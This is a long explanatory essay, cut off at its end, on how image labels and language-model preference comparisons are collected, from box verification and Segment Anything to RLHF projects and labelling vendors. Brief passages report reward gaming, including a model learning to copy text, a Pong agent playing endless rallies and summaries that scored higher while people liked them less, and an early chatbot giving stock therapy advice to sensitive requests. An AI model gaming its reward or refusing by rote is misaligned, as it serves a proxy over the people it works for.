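Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, had annotators check boxes instead of drawing them. The researchers knew which objects each image contained, but not where they were. A program proposed a box for each object and got 43% right, counting a box as right if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.5. Five annotators then answered Yes or No to each proposal, at 1.6 seconds per answer, and the program retrained on the boxes they accepted. A rejected box has an IoU below 0.5 with the true box, so the program could also rule out every candidate whose IoU with the rejected box was 0.5 or more before it proposed new boxes.

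After people had spent 5.8 hours answering, 83% of the boxes were right. A detector trained on them scored 45 out of 100 for average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy. A detector trained on hand-drawn boxes scored 51, but drawing them would have taken 33 to 53 hours. With only 5.8 hours of drawing, the score would have been 33 at best.

A year later the same group made drawing boxes much faster. People normally draw a box by dragging from one corner to the opposite one, but the corners usually lie in empty space, so they have to guess and adjust. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017) asked annotators to click on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points instead. This took 7.0 seconds per box, compared with 34.5 for drawing and checking a box in Su and colleagues' workflow. (The 34.5 is a sum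 of medians, which are lower than the averages given earlier.) The new boxes matched a reference as closely as experts' boxes did.

Checking machine-made boxes took 4.5 seconds per object, still about 2.5 seconds faster than extreme clicking, but it produced about six times as many bad boxes. Only 81% of the checked boxes were right, compared with 97% for extreme clicking.

Much of the quality came from a qualifying test that showed people their mistakes and let them retry until they passed. The test raised the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.7 from 68% to 91%. Hiding one gold image in each batch of ten as well raised it only to 92.5%.

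### Open Images: labels from a classifier's guesses

Google used both methods for Open Images, a dataset of 9.2 million photographs. Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) report in *The Open Images Dataset V4* that annotators drew 90% of its 15.4 million boxes by extreme clicking, at 7.4 seconds each. For about 10% of the boxes in the training set, they checked a program's proposals. To qualify, annotators had to draw 800 practice boxes with an IoU above 0.84; experts reach about 0.88 with each other. The team then found it unnecessary to check each box. Pilot studies showed that careful annotators could still make mistakes, because people in some parts of the world include the whole arm when asked to mark a hand. The team added common mistakes like this one to the examples annotators saw before each session.

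The dataset also names what each photograph contains, using 19,794 categories. Nobody can remember that many, so classifiers proposed labels and people confirmed or rejected them. When Google used crowdworkers, it took the majority answer of seven. When it used trained annotators, it took the majority answer of three for difficult categories, such as ginger beer, and relied on one annotator for easy categories.

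For the training images, Google used dozens of classifiers to propose labels and had people check some of the low-confidence labels as well as the high-confidence ones. For the validation and test images, people checked only labels to which one classifier gave a confidence above 0.5. If that classifier missed a cat, nobody checked for it, so its presence counts as unknown and a better model that finds it gets no credit. Errors do more harm in a test set than in training data, so it would have made more sense to use the wider range of proposed labels for the test images.

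### Segment Anything: from assisted clicking to automatic masks

Masks were still slow to draw, at about 80 seconds each in COCO. In 2023 Meta released the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object when a person clicks on it. *Segment Anything* describes how the company built the model and its training data together, in three stages. Annotators could outline anything with a clear boundary and didn't have to name it.

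In the assisted-manual stage, annotators made masks with the model's help, starting with the most prominent objects and moving on once a mask took more than 30 seconds. *Segment Anything* (2023) reports that the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14 as Meta retrained the model on their work. In the semi-automatic stage, the model first filled in the masks it was confident about, and annotators added what it had missed. The average time for the masks they added rose back to 34 seconds because only the harder objects were left. The number of masks per image rose from 44 to 72, including the automatic ones. *From SAM to SAM 2* (2024), a comparison of Meta's models, reports that this stage produced 5.9 million masks on 180,000 images.

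In the last stage, the model made all the masks. It worked through a grid of points on each of 11 million images and produced 1.1 billion masks, about 100 per image. Even at 14 seconds each, people would have needed more than four million hours to make them.

Time per mask is a poor measure of progress when a model proposes labels for people to check. If the model handles all the easy objects, people are left with the harder ones, so their average time per mask rises even though the total work per image falls.

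### SAM 2: carrying a mask through a video

Video multiplies the work, since an object needs a mask in every frame. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, went through three phases and compared them in a controlled experiment:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help from models | SAM, separately in each frame | SAM in the first frame; an early SAM 2 carries the mask forward | SAM 2 throughout, corrected with clicks |
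| Seconds per frame | 37.8 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Frames edited by a person | 100% | 23% | 19% |
| Masks close to Phase 1's (IoU above 0.75) | – | 86.4% | 89.1% |
| The same, small objects only | – | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Objects tracked for the dataset | 16,000 | 63,500 | 197,000 |

Annotators labelled six frames for each second of video, so a video of average length (14 seconds) has 84 frames to label. Tracking one object through all of them would take 53 minutes at the Phase 1 speed and just over six minutes at the Phase 3 speed.

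In Phase 2, an annotator who found a bad mask halfway through a video had to make a new one from scratch. SAM 2 stores information about how the object looked earlier in the video, so in Phase 3 a click or two was often enough to fix the mask. A separate group of annotators checked every finished track and sent unsatisfactory ones back. SAM 2 also proposed objects automatically, because people tended to pick conspicuous ones, and 451,700 of the resulting tracks passed the same check.

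When the researchers trained a model on only 50,000 tracks, they got better results with the tracks that annotators had edited most than with a random selection. A pre-label that nobody needs to change adds little, since the model could already produce it.

### SAM 3: separating proposal, checking and correction

A SAM mask has no name attached, so the model can't be asked for every cat in a picture. Meta's SAM 3, from November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines everything that fits it. Its training data therefore had to record whether any matching object lacked a mask, as well as whether each mask was good. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, divided the labelling into five steps:

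1. Phrase proposal: a model writes a caption for the image, and a program extracts phrases from it.
2. Mask proposal: a segmentation model outlines every object that seems to fit a phrase.
3. Mask verification: a checker accepts or rejects each mask. It must fit the phrase and have no holes or missing parts.
4. Exhaustivity verification: a checker looks at the accepted masks and decides whether any matching object still lacks one.
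5. Correction: if something is missing, a person adds it, using the original SAM in a web browser. Objects too crowded to separate can share one mask.

Annotators could also reject a phrase that was too vague to outline or still unclear after they looked it up. Removing these phrases raises agreement between annotators.

In Phase 1, people did all the checking. Meta then used their accept and reject decisions to train two "AI verifiers", versions of its language model Llama 3.2 that can process images. The mask verifier receives a wide view of the image with the object in a box, a close-up with the mask highlighted, and a condensed version of the human guidelines, and it picks one of five answers. The exhaustivity verifier receives the image with boxes around all the accepted objects and picks one of six. Meta also drew training examples from corrections, since a mask added by hand is presumably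 good. It trained a shared model on more than 200 million examples from both tasks, then refined a separate verifier for each task on about 10 million of the better human labels.

| Phase | Who checked | New material | Phrases paired with an image or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 1.2 million images | 4.3 million |
| 2 | People and AI verifiers | 2.4 million images | 122.2 million |
| 3 | Mainly AI verifiers | 1.6 million images | 19.5 million |
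| 4 | People | 52,500 videos | 134,300 |

In the first three phases, 88.5% of the pairs are negatives, meaning that nothing in the image fits the phrase. Many were deliberately chosen to mislead the model. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the system might suggest "tabby cat" or "Chihuahua", and it kept a suggestion only if the version of SAM 3 at the time wrongly outlined something for it. Meta also made a synthetic dataset of 1.4 billion masks with no human checking.

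To test the verifiers, the researchers took items that several people had judged, set one person's answer aside, and treated the majority answer among the others as correct. On mask quality, the verifier matched the majority 77.7% of the time and the person matched it 75% of the time. On exhaustivity, the figures were 81.1% for the verifier and 81.8% for the person. Carion and colleagues describe this as reaching and even surpassing human performance. But a model trained on millions of human answers learns how people usually answer, so it should predict a majority better than one person who has lapses and habits. If most annotators overlook the same kind of flaw, the verifier will probably overlook it too, and this test would count its answer as correct.

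### How much time the verifiers saved

The researchers also timed people on the same set of images and phrases under four arrangements. They chose unusual foods and drinks, on which they had trained neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers. The figures are seconds of human work per phrase:

| | Object present | Object absent | Typical mix (88.5% absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person starts from the phrase alone | 236 | 71 | 90 |
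| Person starts from proposed masks | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| Separate steps, all done by people | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| Separate steps, AI verifiers do the checking | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Pre-labels alone cut the time only from 90 seconds to 86. Splitting the job into separate steps cut it to 50, and the verifiers then cut it to 23, roughly doubling the output.

More than three quarters of the time the verifiers saved came from phrases that matched nothing in the picture. Without verifiers, a person must look up an unfamiliar food and search the picture for it before reporting that it is absent. Where the object was present, the verifiers made the work only about 1.4 times as fast, because people still had to fix the masks. If half the phrases in a project had a match, the average time would fall from 118.5 seconds to 79, making the work 1.5 times as fast. A company outlining cars in street photographs,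 nearly all of which contain cars, should expect a speedup closer to that.

Carion and colleagues conclude that the four arrangements produce labels of similar quality, but they infer this from the verifiers' accuracy rather than from a comparison of the finished labels.

A separate experiment does suggest that machine-checked labels are useful for training. The researchers added three kinds of food labels to their general training data: SAM 3's raw proposals, proposals filtered by the AI verifiers, and proposals checked and corrected by people. With enough examples, the filtered labels worked about as well as the human-checked ones, and the raw proposals did much worse. Without the general data, which people had helped to check, the filtered labels did noticeably worse than the human-checked ones.

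The larger quantity of synthetic data did not make up for the lack of human work either. In a set of shorter training runs, a model trained on existing public datasets scored 23.7 on Meta's benchmark. Adding the synthetic data raised the score to 32.8. Adding the 52 million masks from the first three phases instead, where people had corrected the failures, raised it to 45.5. Adding both raised it to 47.4.

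### Video and radar images

Pre-labels can also slow people down. Annotators outlining the objects in videos that matched a phrase took 2,307 seconds per phrase when they started from the phrase alone, and 3,221 seconds when they checked and corrected SAM 3's proposals. They found 9% more objects with the proposals, but each object also took about 27% longer. Whether the extra objects justify the extra time depends on the use. Missing objects were the main fault of older detection datasets, and the proposals helped annotators notice objects they would otherwise have missed.

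*Promptable Foundation Models for SAR Remote Sensing* (2026) reports a test of a SAM-based tool for marking snow avalanches in satellite radar images. When the researchers compared the tool with marking by hand on the same 25 images, the median speedup was 60%, a clear gain (p = 0.00001). A geoscientist's overall times, one to three minutes per image by hand and about 5 to 30 seconds with the tool, suggest a larger gain of six to twelve times. The 25-image comparison relied on a single expert, who marked every image twice and may have been quicker the second time.

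### Whether people accept wrong pre-labels

A tired annotator may accept whatever the model proposes, and a dataset built that way would mostly record the model's predictions. In the 2016 box-checking study, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that 14.8% of Yes judgements were wrong, compared with 8.5% of No judgements, and concluded that people are slightly too lenient.

If these figures are shares of the answers given, they don't show that the annotators were lenient. Suppose that 42% of the boxes were right, about the program's starting level, and that annotators misjudged 11% of the good boxes and 11% of the bad ones. Then 14.6% of Yes answers and 8.2% of No answers would be wrong without any leniency. Most of the disputed boxes were also borderline, with an IoU near 0.5. One annotator tended to reject such boxes and two tended to accept them. Detectors trained on these answers did about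 as well as detectors trained on simulated perfect ones.

Ravi and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they compare masks made with SAM 2's proposals to masks made frame by frame. Annotators edited fewer frames in Phase 3 than in Phase 2, yet their masks were slightly closer to the Phase 1 reference. Every Phase 3 mask of a large object passed the IoU check against that reference, which is reassuring, but more than a quarter of the masks of small objects failed. Some of these failures occur because a slight difference in outline lowers IoU more for a small shape. It is hard to say how many are due to carelessness without knowing how closely two Phase 1 annotators would match each other.

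Annotators relabelling ImageNet accepted about half of GPT-4o's answers, so they were not simply approving everything, but that rate can't show how many of the accepted answers were right. A proper test would give the same images to annotators with and without pre-labels, include some deliberately wrong pre-labels, and compare both groups' labels with labels made independently by other people.

Screen design also affects which mistakes a careless person makes. In LSUN, every image started as "No" and workers had to press a key to change it, so a worker who did nothing would have left out good images rather than let in bad ones. Yu and colleagues also mixed 40 gold images into each batch of 150 and kept only labels on which two workers agreed. They scored half the gold images on their own server because workers could have tampered with the checks that ran in the browser.

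### Whether a benchmark favours the model that helped to label it

Ravi and colleagues labelled their validation and test videos by the Phase 1 method, without SAM 2, because a model tested on masks it had proposed would score well partly by matching its own output. The original SAM still helped to draw the masks, so this method does not fully prevent the bias.

Meta built a benchmark for SAM 3. Its most carefully labelled part, called Gold, has 15,800 images and 168,900 pairs of an image and a phrase. For each pair except the hard negatives, three annotators independently made masks from scratch, again with the original SAM, without seeing SAM 3's output. The hard negatives have only one label each because there are so many. To estimate how well people do on them, the researchers collected extra answers on about a thousand in each of seven subject areas.

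The score combines two abilities:

score = 100 × (accuracy of the masks) × (accuracy about whether the object is there)

Mask accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over increasingly strict IoU thresholds. Presence accuracy is a correlation that is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. SAM 3 scored 54.1 overall and people scored 72.8. People scored 0.77 for masks and 0.94 for presence, compared with 0.66 and 0.82 for SAM 3. The overall gap was widest for everyday but specific things such as "Jeep" or "bunk bed" (42.5 for SAM 3, 71.6 for people) and much narrower in crowded scenes (61.1 for SAM 3, 70.4 for people). When the AI verifiers filtered SAM 3's output, its overall score rose to 62.3.

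The human figure is an upper estimate. Because many phrases are ambiguous, the researchers used the best-matching pair among the three annotators for each item, and compared SAM 3 with whichever annotator it matched best. On the items with three sets of labels, people scored 76.2 by this method but 55.5 with a randomly chosen pair. SAM 3's score of 54.1 is close to 55.5, but this doesn't show human-level performance, because SAM 3's score uses the best match among three annotators and the 55.5 does not.

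The strongest rival system scored 24.6, less than half of SAM 3's result. Similarities in how edges were drawn are unlikely to explain much of this gap, because Meta also used SAM to turn several rivals' boxes into masks. The gap was just as wide when the researchers scored boxes instead of masks, at 55.7 to 24.5. The hard negatives may even put SAM 3 at a disadvantage, if Meta chose them as it did for training, by looking for phrases that an earlier version got wrong.

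SAM 3's larger advantage is probably familiarity with the task. Only 7% of the phrases in Gold were absent from the labelled data used to train it, and phrases in both came from similar sources. On COCO's 80 categories, SAM 3 and its rival DINO-X are almost level at finding boxes, with average precision of 56.4 and 56.0. On Gold, they score 55.7 and 22.5. Gold is a harder test, with far more categories and many phrases for objects that aren't in the image, so SAM 3 may well be that much better at it. It also led on another part of Meta's benchmark, drawn from existing datasets, where 57% of the phrases were new to it. It scored 42.6 there, against 12.5 for the best rival. The new phrases make that comparison fairer on vocabulary, but some of the reference masks came from SAM 2, which makes it less fair on edges.

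## Comparisons as training data for language models, 2017 to 2022

After 2017, developers who wanted to train language models on human judgement mostly settled on comparisons as labels. They couldn't label a model's writing the way they labelled images, with one correct answer decided in advance, because the same post can have many good summaries.

### Why comparisons replaced scores

The method came from research on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody had a formula for scoring backflips, and people can't easily demonstrate one in such a body, but they can recognise a good one. So people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called the two equal or said that they couldn't compare them. The robot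 learned to flip repeatedly and land upright from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made in under an hour.

The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score each one because people gave comparisons much more consistently. When a program supplied perfect answers in place of people, comparisons worked much better than scores for the robots, but neither was consistently better for Atari games. The main argument for comparisons is therefore that people find them easier to make.

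### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can give. In one early language project, 60,000 human labels had to cover two million practice outputs. A reward model supplies the missing scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number, r, instead of predicting the next word. During training it scores the answer that the annotator chose and the one that the annotator rejected, and the developer minimises this loss:

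loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). It turns the gap between the scores into the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.0 and the rejected one 0.2. The gap is 0.8, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the gap would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

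Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the choice was less expected (in proportion to 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second). A careless click on the worse answer therefore changes the scores more than a correct label does. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one label to about 3.0.

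When annotators disagree about a pair, the reward model can't tell whether the minority were careless or had different tastes.

The language model then writes answers to many prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes answers with high rewards more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model keeps the answers close to the kind of text in the reward model's training data.

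### Annotators who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The model's tasks were to continue stories in a happy or vividly descriptive style and to summarise Reddit posts or news articles. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a labelling company, picked the best of four outputs at a time. Their instructions were only a few lines long, and the researchers added 50 to 100 examples they had labelled themselves.

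To check the freelancers, Scale had a small group of trusted annotators label many items, and used the items that several annotators agreed on as gold items. The gold items all came from the original model, so they looked less and less like the real work as training changed the model's writing.

Annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to summaries written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy, and it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles.

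Ziegler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the copying. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from this model accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Annotators could also work faster by relying on a quick check of whether each sentence appeared in the original.

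The agreement figures for Reddit summaries fit the second explanation. Two annotators picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time and two researchers did so 61% of the time, but an annotator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. The annotators seem to have shared a standard that differed from the researchers'. However, the sample was only 100 items, and on the happy stories annotators agreed slightly more with the researchers (44%) than with each other (38%).

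The reward model did learn the criteria that the instructions mentioned. Under the instructions for the happy stories, annotators had to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. When a coding error reversed the sign of the reward one night, the language model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

### Closer supervision

A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), much of the same team tried again with Reddit summaries and supervised the annotators much more closely. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few annotators before writing the full instructions. The instructions ranked the qualities of a good summary, with faithfulness to the essence of the post first and style last.

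The team hired new annotators through Upwork and two labelling companies and gave them paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. It kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The team paid by the hour, answered questions in a chat room and held video calls about disagreements. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post.

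Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's items came from a shared pool, so the team could measure agreement. Most batches also included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. If annotators' standards had drifted, their preference between the two would have changed, but it stayed roughly constant.

On one subset of the data, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Over the whole training set, two annotators agreed 72% of the time. Researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, and about 95% of the time where they had discussed the comparisons.

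One of the hard pairs summarised a post by a bride whose mother had left when she was 14 and who was afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses. One summary wrongly said that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but left out most of the post. Four annotators chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. More training might have made them agree, but only by setting how much accuracy should count compared with coverage.

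Taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one label for most pairs, so it could label more pairs. Removing labels that annotators were unsure about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help. This is good evidence that noisy labels are useful for training, at least when the team has already removed the worst annotators through careful supervision.

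Close supervision also gave the researchers a reason to trust annotators' preference for copied sentences in news summaries, which had looked suspicious in 2019. Annotators again preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary. The researchers looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, where the difference was largest. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because news sites write these summaries for people who have already seen the headline.

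### InstructGPT: screening tests and rankings

Labellers can compare a summary with its source text, but most chatbot requests don't include a text to compare the response with. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) collected comparisons for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow users' instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers, and nearly half asked the model to write something new.

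The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It selected candidates on four criteria:

- agreement with researchers on which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political (at least about 75%);
- agreement with researchers on rankings of outputs (also about 75%);
- the quality of their own answers to delicate prompts (about 6 out of 7);
- the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

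The last criterion was a substitute for hiring on demographic grounds, which the law did not allow. The cutoffs were flexible, so the final choice was partly subjective.

Annotators rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked between four and nine outputs to the same prompt. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs and takes little more reading than rating them separately, but the pairs are closely related. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together.

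The instructions changed during the project, from putting helpfulness first when annotators labelled the training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the researchers cared most about these. Annotators therefore judged the finished model partly by a standard that the reward model hadn't learned. This makes the finished model's results more impressive, but the training labels didn't fully measure what the researchers wanted.

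The annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired from the same sources without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement, although the groups may not have judged equally difficult outputs. The second group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did, so the preference was not limited to the annotators who trained the model.

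To test this more directly, the researchers divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the annotators they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that the annotators had similar standards, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected annotators who agreed with them.

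As in the earlier test-retest example, a model that always predicts the favourite can match people's choices more often than those choices match each other. The closeness of 72.4% and 72.6% therefore doesn't show that the reward model had reached the limit set by human disagreement.

### Anthropic: live conversations and loose instructions

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had people talk to a chatbot about anything they liked. At each turn the annotator chose one of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. The researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

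Bai and colleagues began with experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, and found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They judged these people by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, assuming that people who write well also judge well, and kept working with the best. They later vetted workers from Upwork in a similar way. Reading a few conversations is quicker than measuring agreement, but the researchers did not test their assumption before relying on it. When they later compared labels on about 320 samples, researchers and annotators agreed only about 63% of the time. The researchers call this poor, though they suspect that the sample was unusually hard.

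The reward model still picked the better answer 86% of the time on separate comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The labels were less reliable on honesty. The researchers had told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and annotators often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. In the separate test, the reward model's worst mistakes all involved honesty. In one, it scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections well above an admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both answers, so part of the problem may be that the reward model had been trained only on text written by models.

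For the harmlessness data, annotators tried to provoke the chatbot into harmful responses and chose the more harmful one at each turn. This let them explore how badly the chatbot could behave but moved the conversations further from good behaviour. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Early versions of the trained chatbot gave stock answers to anything sensitive, such as advice to seek therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that annotators should choose the better response instead.

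### Comparing the agreement figures

The projects' agreement percentages aren't directly comparable, because two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when there are four outputs and 50% of the time when there are two. The figures in brackets correct for chance agreement in the same way as kappa, assuming that people choose each position equally often.

| | Two annotators | Annotator and researcher | Two researchers |
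|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy stories (best of 4) | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries (best of 4) | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries (better of 2) | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened annotators (rankings) | 72.6% | – | – |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened annotators (rankings) | 77.3% | – | – |
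| Bai and colleagues, conversations (better of 2) | – | 63% (0.26) | – |

Researchers' agreement with each other on Reddit summaries was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020, while annotators' agreement with researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Supervision and training are the most likely causes of the rise, though the models that wrote the summaries had also changed. Researchers wrote the instructions and presumably took the task seriously, but still agreed with each other at only about 0.5, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement comes from the task itself.

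Anthropic's 0.26 is closer to the 2019 level. Loose instructions or the wide range of topics could explain this, but the overall agreement figures aren't enough to tell which.

### Ratings, rankings, graded scales and ties

Ziegler and colleagues tried having annotators rate outputs from 1 to 10, which can show how good an answer is and not only which of two is better, but they gave it up. Good annotators often used different parts of the scale, so their scores needed adjusting before they could be compared. Scores also clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so someone who gave these to everything could pass the quality checks. And as the model improved, annotators got used to better outputs and their scores drifted. Comparisons avoid this drift because annotators see both outputs at once.

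Ranking several outputs or choosing the best of four saves reading time because the annotator reads the prompt only once. Comparing outputs is difficult, however, when each has a different fault. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary instead, since two people who name different problems may still agree that both are real.

Graded scales record how strong a preference is, but these projects made little use of that information in training. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale mainly to pick out reliable labels for testing reward models. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. Stiennon's team, however, found that their reward model did better when they kept the uncertain labels.

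Developers also treat ties differently. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. Anthropic's dataset contains no ties. Forcing a choice between equally good answers adds noise, but leaving ties out gives the reward model no direct evidence that two answers are equally good.

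Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same outputs from Alpaca, a small open model. They converted the 1-to-7 ratings into preferences, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. These preferences conflicted with the direct comparisons in 58% of 500 pairs judged by people, and in 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs judged by the language model GPT-3.5.

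These figures overstate the conflict between ratings and comparisons, partly because "equal" counted as a separate answer. A person who rated both responses 6 and then preferred one of them was counted as inconsistent. Equal ratings were probably common, since people gave the top score to a large proportion of responses. People also disagreed a lot within a single format. One person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie, so at least 37% of those judgements conflicted without any change of format. The rest of the conflict may still be a real effect of whether people were asked to rate or compare. In the examples the researchers examined, people gave higher ratings to responses that contained more information, but preferred the more accurate response when they saw two side by side.

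The evaluation format also affected which model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers from Alpaca. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the system trained on comparisons improved on Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the system trained on ratings by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points respectively. Comparisons therefore appeared to be much better training data only when people also used comparisons to evaluate the results.

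### Why developers collect new comparisons for each model

A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people have compared, and the outputs change during training. Christiano and colleagues saw this problem in the table-tennis game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Stiennon and colleagues found something similar with summaries. A little training against the reward model improved the summaries, but with more training people liked them less, even as its scores for them kept rising. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

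The obvious remedy is to label outputs from the newest model, which Ziegler and colleagues tried doing continuously. Annotators preferred the resulting model's summaries about 65% of the time over those of a model trained on the same number of labels collected in advance. Continuous collection made no difference for the story tasks, however, and by the time Scale had identified a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. Ziegler's team recommended collecting labels in large batches instead and keeping the reward model fixed between batches, and Stiennon's team did so.

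Bai and colleagues retrained their chatbot roughly every week for about five weeks and gave each new version to annotators. To check that fresh data helped, they trained two chatbots on about 44,000 comparisons each. One was trained only on comparisons from the earliest model, and the other on an equal mixture of comparisons from that model, from a version that used a reward model to pick its best response, and from the weekly versions. Annotators clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture. The newer models' outputs are a plausible reason, but Bai and colleagues think their annotators probably also improved during the project, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

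Comparisons get harder as models improve. Anthropic's final reward model predicted annotators' choices 74% of the time for the earliest model's outputs, 70% for the second group and 67% for the weekly versions. Each new round of labels covers the answers the developer most needs to judge, but those labels are probably less reliable.

### Where the practice stands in 2026

Collecting comparisons repeatedly became standard. Lambert cites Meta's Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages. Old comparisons become less useful when the model changes, whereas an image mask of a car stays correct whichever model learns from it.

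Developers have also replaced some human comparisons with AI feedback or automatic checks. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one without a human labeller. They can do the same for precise instructions, such as a request for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g".

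Lambert reports that many teams new to the method now skip human comparisons because of the cost, and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. The balance between human and AI judgements in the leading models is not public. No developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected, so the four projects from 2019 to 2022 remain unusually detailed evidence. Besides comparisons, developers now use people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks that are still difficult for the best models.

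## Managed vendors: instructions, review and annotators who use AI, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who trained the first summarisation models could call an annotator to discuss a disagreement. A developer that needs a million comparisons usually buys them from a managed vendor such as Scale AI, and may see only the annotators' finished work. The developer can still choose the vendor, write the instructions and check the data. The best evidence on image labels suggests that the instructions matter more than the vendor's own review.

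### What a contract involves

Lambert describes how developers buy feedback data from vendors. Vendors can organise only so many annotators at once, so they favour customers with large budgets and well-known names, and a new team may struggle to get data quickly. Vendors often discount the first batches to attract customers. For popular subjects such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to book annotators weeks in advance. Booking ahead is awkward because the comparisons should cover outputs from the current model. If training runs late, the developer can't simply postpone the annotators, and may pay for judgements of a model it has little confidence in.

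The two sides then agree on detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might run for six weeks. During calibration in the first weeks, the developer inspects the batches and tells the vendor what to change. It expects to discard more of these batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

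This schedule works only if the developer can train and test a model on each batch within days. A first-time team often can't, so it has little useful feedback to give the vendor, and the contract runs out before the data improve. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never reached a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business.

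He also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Some have advertised companies as customers without ever working for them. Lambert names no vendors, so it is hard to judge how common such disputes are. Default contract terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, which probably helps explain why so few developers have published theirs.

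### Llama 2: new comparisons every week

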